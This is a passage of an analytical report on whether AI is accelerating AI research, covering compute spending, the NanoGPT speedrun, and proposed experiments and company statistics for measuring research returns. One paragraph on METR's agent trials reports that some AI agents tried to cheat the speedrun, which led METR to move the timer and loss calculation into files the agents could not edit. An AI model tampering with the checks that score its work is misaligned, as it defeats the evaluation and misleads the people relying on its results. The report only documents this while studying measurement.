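Spending data give some support to METR's figure. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Progress at the old pace already relied on rapid growth in compute, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than the trend. If total spending stayed on trend and research already used half of the chips, research could at most have doubled its compute relative to trend by taking all the rest. If AI also produced a tenfold gain in labour, it would account for 80 per cent of the combined effect of labour and compute. With a smaller gain in labour, compute would account for more, and the average since 2023 could hide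 faster growth in the past year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies allocate compute, which could resolve much of this uncertainty.

Some of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI the company would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra experiments, and METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's way of counting is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, because the part of the acceleration that came from more chips would not recur on fixed hardware.

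### Can the acceleration feed itself?

Cotra calls METR's findings the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If better models speed up research on the next ones, and the speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period.

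In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam cites sharply diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources that companies need to keep up the pace, and the absence of any sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens the last point but not the others. If doubling the pace of progress takes ten times the labour, as Cotra estimates, returns are diminishing steeply. Cotra infers from the doubling that researchers must have sped up enormously, but the same ratio means that the next doubling will take another enormous speed-up.

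Even keeping the present pace requires effort to triple every year relative to the old trend, if r is 1 and efficiency is growing at twice its old rate. If chips for experiments stay on trend, Greenblatt's equation implies that labour must rise about sevenfold in a year, so staff who are 12 times as productive today would have to be nearly 90 times as productive a year from now.

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort per index point, when r is 1, allows a rough check on Naam's estimate. If staff productivity rose 12-fold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, it rose by 15.5 log per cent a point, or less if Anthropic's internal models are better still. If the supply of chips for experiments grows at the same rate, research effort does too, which puts it almost exactly at the threshold. On fixed hardware, only labour contributes,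 with a weight of 0.55, so research effort rises by 8.5 per cent a point and the feedback would have to be nearly twice as strong to reach the threshold. The feedback would already be strong enough if r were 2, but would fall well short if, as seems likely, the staff are overestimating their own productivity.

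## Which experiments and data would distinguish the models?

Labour, experiment compute and training methods all changed at AI companies within about a year, so the recent acceleration can't be cleanly attributed to any one of them. Experiments can vary these factors one at a time. The cheapest experiments use small models, which makes the results precise but hard to apply to the largest training runs. Most of the data on large runs are already in the companies' records.

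### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. Training ends when the model's loss on a held-out part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. Everyone uses the same data, but contestants can change the network design, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and the low-level code. Because machines vary slightly in speed, contestants re-time the current record on their own machine and report the difference.

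METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach checked whether this speed-up is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is measured in operations instead of seconds. Gundlach had AI models estimate how many training operations each record took. Nearly all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The starting program already used the chips well, so earlier gains in chip use don't appear in the contest.

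Gundlach estimates progress of 1.6-fold a year by treating the contest as a proxy for everything researchers have learned about training GPT-2-like models since 2019. Counting from the start of the contest gives a higher rate, 6.5-fold a year, because contestants began by copying known techniques. They had mostly caught up by January 2025, and from then to April 2026 training time fell by 57 per cent, which is equivalent to progress of about twofold a year. The choice of starting date therefore affects the estimate far more than any error in timing the runs.

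The contest isolates the effect of research at a fixed, small training scale. If efficiency rose only as a by-product of larger training runs, contestants should have made no progress, because their runs kept getting smaller. METR credits imported ideas with a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ideas with a threefold gain and ideas invented in the contest with a 1.6-fold gain. Some of the imported ideas may have come from laboratories that were scaling up their runs, but the gain from ideas invented in the contest is by itself evidence against the simplest training-scale model.

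The result may not carry over to large models. Contestants tune their programs to one model size and one target loss, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. But Gundlach points to training curves in the speedrun's repository that show similar, though slightly smaller, gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The rules also exclude gains from better data.

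Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate is close to the 1.58-fold rate that the MIT scaling study implies for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the agreement is partly coincidental, because for 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain and the MIT experiments only a 2.9-fold gain.

### Counting the failures

Fitting efficiency against cumulative effort requires a log of every attempt, including failures. Suppose each idea takes five hours to test. At first one idea in three works, but after efficiency has doubled, only one in six does. A log of only the successes would show five hours per improvement throughout, which implies a difficulty term (β) of zero. The full log would show the time per improvement rising from 15 hours to 30. If every improvement raises efficiency by the same proportion, the true β is 1.

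The closest anyone has come to such a log is METR's study of what speedrun improvements cost. METR interviewed two contributors, who said that six of their records had taken 142 hours, mostly spent on failed ideas. Together, those records improved the time by 9.8 per cent. For one record, a contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked. METR used a language model to estimate the hours for the other records, then raised the estimates by 58 per cent to match the interviews. This gave a total of about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for the whole contest.

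An error in the estimated hours would bias β only if the error grew or shrank over time. The total also leaves out background work, such as the roughly 500 hours of thinking and discussion that one contributor alone reported over a year.

METR found that a 1 per cent gain cost about the same when training took three minutes as when it took one and a half. Efficiency had doubled in between, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0. But the cost of a 1 per cent gain was about $200 before January 2025 and $2,500 afterwards, and fitting a single β to both periods gives about 1.5. Much of the rise in cost comes from the switch from importing improvements to inventing them, since METR estimates that an invented improvement takes about eight times as much work per 1 per cent as an imported one. A useful log would therefore record where each idea came from, as well as its date, hours, compute and measured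 effect.

The later records are also too few to measure β precisely. The estimated effort per record averages 13 hours, with a standard deviation of 8. If we split the 64 records since January 2025 into two halves, the ratio of their average effort has a standard error of at least 15 per cent. With a β of 0.5, the second half would take only about 24 per cent more effort than the first, so we can't rule that value out. With a β of 1, it would take about 53 per cent more, which is less plausible if the language model's estimates are right.

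### AI agents as test subjects

An AI agent can log every attempt automatically. In METR's speedrun trial, agents based on six models each had up to $10,000 and five days. With the newer models, each doubling of spending added a roughly equal gain, as on a learning curve. The gains were small, about 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 per cent for GPT-5.5.

The raw logs showed progress for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the gains disappeared when METR re-ran the final programs, because the agents had mistaken lucky runs for improvements. Some agents also tried to cheat, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files that the agents couldn't edit. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled improvements that people had made since then, so a curve fitted to those runs would partly measure memory.

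*Aster* (2026) reports that another AI system took eight iterations to cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. For most of the AI-assisted records, though, outsiders don't know the number of failures or the compute used.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) used a larger design, in which agents tried to reproduce 19 speedrun records. Some got no hint, while others got pseudocode, a description or a short paper explaining the improvement. Comparing their progress would show how much effort an agent saves by knowing the idea, which makes this a controlled comparison between inventing an improvement and importing one. Covering every combination of record, hint, model and search method three times took 6,840 agent runs, averaging about ten hours each.

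Test results for AI agents also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR's tests left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

### Randomised budgets of labour and compute

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Random assignment removes the reverse causation that affects company data, where promising teams attract bigger budgets. Such an experiment could measure the duplication exponent (λ), the weight of each input and how easily one can replace the other.

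Suppose some teams get four times the usual labour, others four times the compute, and others four times both. The table shows how fast efficiency should grow at first, relative to teams with ordinary budgets. Compute has a weight of two thirds in research effort, as company spending suggests.

| Model | Four times the labour | Four times the compute | Four times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
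| λ = 1, Cobb-Douglas | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| λ = 0.5, Cobb-Douglas | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2 |
| λ = 1, strong complements (σ = 0.2) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4 |

The last column gives λ, because quadrupling both inputs multiplies the pace by 4^λ. If the pace rises fourfold with both inputs but hardly at all with either alone, labour and compute are strong complements. The trial has to be short, because teams that progress faster will run into harder problems sooner. The teams also have to work separately, because if one copied another's discovery, extra resources would look less useful.

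Researchers could measure β by giving teams identical budgets but different starting points. Efficiency roughly doubled between record 20 and record 70 of the speedrun, so if β is 2/3, teams starting from record 70 should improve 37 per cent more slowly than teams starting from record 20. An agent that remembers what happened after record 20 would have an unfair advantage when starting there, which would make β look too high.

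Running such trials with people is expensive. If the logarithm of a team's progress has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, reliably distinguishing a λ of 1 from a λ of 0.5 takes about nine teams in each of the four groups. If an ordinary budget is one person for four weeks at $150 an hour, labour alone costs about $2.2 million.

Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for people. With an ordinary budget of $1,000, of which $800 goes to experiments, the same design costs about $90,000. But several copies of one model may try the same ideas, which would make λ lower than it is for a varied group of people. Agents may also waste experiments. METR gave agents continuous access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs.

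A small contest can also give compute too little weight. One speedrun contributor spent about $3,000 on compute for 18 records. METR found that the six records it asked about took an average of 24 hours each. At that rate, the labour for all 18 was worth about $65,000, so compute made up less than 5 per cent of the cost. Josephson and colleagues found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Trials at several model sizes would show whether compute's weight rises with model size.

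### Ablations at several training scales

Repeating the same ablation at several scales isolates κ, the exponent that describes how fast an innovation's gain rises with training compute. If κ is close to zero for most innovations, larger runs did little to raise measured efficiency. If efficiency gains came only from training scale, the combined gain would have to rise roughly as compute to the power 0.75 to match past progress.

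Experiments need to span a wide range of scales. A gain that grows as C^0.05 increases by only 12 per cent between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an experimenter could easily mistake for noise, but by 58 per cent between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP.

The cost also rises with scale. Gundlach cites a 2024 rental price of $3.44 an hour for an H100. At that price and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs about $240, one of 10²² about $24,000, and one of 10²⁴ about $2.4 million. A university could afford to test a few dozen components at 10²⁰ FLOP and the most important ones at 10²², but only a company could routinely test at 10²⁴.

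Poor tuning can look like scale dependence. If an experimenter tunes an old component on small models and keeps those settings for large ones, the component will look worse as the models grow. Each version needs its own tuning at each scale, which multiplies the number of runs. Even then, κ might change at scales beyond the largest run.

### Old methods on new data, and the reverse

Epoch AI suggests that most software progress could come from better data. Isolating that contribution requires training old and new methods on old and new data, in all four combinations, because the benefit of new methods can depend on the data they are paired with. Suppose old methods with old data need 100 units of compute to reach a given score, new methods alone cut that to 50, new data alone cuts it to 25, and both together cut it to 20. The new methods then save half the compute on old data but only a fifth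 on new data.

Patel and Han have already done this with public recipes and datasets at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The next step is to repeat it with larger models, synthetic data and text commissioned from experts. Running all four combinations at 10²² FLOP would cost about $100,000, before tuning.

The choice of test could distort the result. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's HellaSwag score using less than a third of the tokens, by training on a newer dataset, FineWeb-Edu. Gundlach warns that FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble HellaSwag. GPT-2 also trained on the same text many times, so some of the saving came from using data better. Gundlach guesses that better data quality, at a fixed amount of data, made training two to four times as efficient over the period.

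No result from this experiment would directly favour one of the four models. But if data turned out to matter most, measures of research effort would have to include spending on data, and every estimate of the returns to research (r) would change.

### Forecasts scored on later data

A model that fits past data well may still forecast badly, as comparisons of Wright's law and Moore's law have shown for other technologies. For algorithmic efficiency, researchers could, at almost no expense, fit each model to data up to a certain date, publish its forecast and compare it with later data.

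The speedrun shows how far off such a forecast can be. In the eight months to January 2025, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to about 200 seconds. Extending that rate would have put the record below two seconds by April 2026, but it was about 85 seconds. The early rate mostly reflected how fast people could copy known ideas.

A fairer test starts in January 2025. By METR's estimates, contributors had spent about 330 hours by then and spent another 1,320 by April 2026. If each 1 per cent gain took the same number of hours, the record was about 130 seconds halfway through those 1,320 hours. The table shows the record that each model, fitted to the first half, would have forecast for April 2026.

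| Model fitted to the first half | Forecast for April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constant cost per 1 per cent gain (β = 0) | 85 seconds |
| Learning curve, no effort before May 2024 | 106 seconds |
| Learning curve, 10,000 hours before May 2024 | 87 seconds |

If it includes only the contest's own hours, the learning curve is off by 21 seconds, far more than any timing error. Adding 10,000 hours of outside research nearly eliminates the discrepancy, but the exponent b then has to be about 7. The test therefore rejects the version that counts only contest hours, but not the general form. It also assumes that the effort required stayed constant, which METR inferred from rough estimates of hours. The test therefore shows how a real log would work but doesn't settle the question.

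Forecasters should publish two forecasts, one using their own projection of research effort and one updated later with the actual effort. Otherwise a good model could fail the test because a company hired more people than expected. The test also needs a period in which research effort deviates from its trend.

### Records that only companies have

Most of the data that would settle these questions are inside AI companies, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes in making the case for publication. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of statistics that companies could measure and share:

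- the training compute of each model since 2024, including post-training, and efficiency at several training scales
- staff, with researchers separate from engineers and broken down by seniority
- compute for experiments and for AI agents that do research
- total research spending, the share that goes to each input, and a price index to adjust for falling compute prices
- spending on data.

Davidson also asks for the yearly efficiency gain with training compute held at last year's level, which excludes the extra gain from using a larger run. A company that already fits scaling curves to small runs might not need a new large run to estimate this.

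Companies could publish much of this without revealing how many chips or researchers they have. Under steady growth, r depends only on growth rates and spending shares, so companies could publish each series as an index that starts at 100. Monthly figures would be much more useful than yearly averages, because λ and β have different effects in the months after a change in effort.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Answers of 1.26, 1.59 and 2 times as much would mean that labour and compute combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, with λ at 1. Answers of 1.1, 1.28 and 2 would mean that the two are strong complements. The survey would take only a few hours of managers' time, but the answers would be guesses, and managers who want more compute have a reason to exaggerate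 its value.

The other statistics can also be misleading, because a company chooses which tests to use and which staff count as researchers, and it may want its progress to look fast to investors or slow to regulators. Outside auditors with access to the underlying data could check for this bias.

### Why the rate of efficiency progress matters so much

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates which measurements would tell us most about whether AI progress can accelerate on its own. It can in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations, so the variance of this yes-or-no outcome is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25, which is close to the maximum possible.

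Suppose someone then learned the exact rate of efficiency progress. If it was in the slowest fifth of the assumed range, the answer would be no in every simulation and the variance would be zero. If it was in the fastest fifth, the answer would be yes in 85 per cent of simulations and the variance would be 0.13. Averaged over all possible rates, the remaining variance is about 0.14, which is 45 per cent less than at the start. Learning all the other inputs but not the efficiency rate would remove only 24 per cent of the original variance. The last 31 per cent comes from interactions between the efficiency rate and the other inputs, and would disappear only if someone knew both.

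The efficiency rate matters so much partly because the estimated return on efficiency, 1.07, is close to the threshold of 1, so a modest change in the rate can move the return across it. The capability condition holds in 85 per cent of simulations, so its inputs rarely decide the outcome. The efficiency rate is also more uncertain than the other part of the return, the growth of research inputs. The logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with about 0.17 for input growth, so the rate accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the return.

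That ranking depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose. Research inputs grow by 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year in the simulations, but Tadepalli also reports that staff across the whole sector grew by only 23 per cent a year, or 0.21 log points. If the range had started at 0.21, input growth would have accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in the return, and measuring inputs might have been the more valuable step.

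The 45 per cent figure also depends on the model, which assumes that research effort drives efficiency. Even a perfect measurement of the rate of efficiency progress would not test that assumption, because all four explanations can reproduce any steady rate.

### Which tests should come first?

| Test | Calendar time predicts | Learning curve predicts | Rising difficulty predicts | Training scale predicts |
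|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log all effort in a contest at fixed scale | Gains depend on months, not hours | Hours per 1 per cent gain rise in proportion to total hours | Hours per 1 per cent gain rise as A^β when λ is 1 | No gain |
| Quadruple both labour and compute | Same pace | Four times the pace at first | 4^λ times the pace at first | Same pace |
| Start equal teams from early and late records | Same gain | Smaller gain from late records | Smaller gain from late records, by an amount that depends on β | No gain from either |
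| Repeat ablations at several scales | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Gains rise steeply with compute |
| Measure new methods at last year's compute | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain remains | Little of the gain remains |
| Forecast a year in which effort stops growing | Same pace | Slower progress | Slower progress, by less if λ is low | Same pace if training runs keep growing |

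A reasonable order of priority is:

1. Company figures on efficiency at fixed scale, together with the growth and spending share of each input. They describe frontier research directly, they supply both halves of the calculation of r, and companies already have most of the data.
2. Randomised budgets for AI agents, with every attempt logged. For about $100,000, such a trial can separate λ from β and show whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute, which figures from a period of steady growth cannot do.
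3. Ablations and data swaps at up to 10²² FLOP. They show how much of the measured gain would remain on fixed hardware and whether research effort should include spending on data. Universities could run them without any company's cooperation.
4. Registered forecasts and surveys of managers. Both are cheap enough to start at once, but forecasts take at least a year to score and the surveys collect only opinions.
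5. Randomised budgets for human teams. They would give the best estimate of λ for people, but they cost millions of dollars, and AI agents may be doing most of the work by the time the results arrive.
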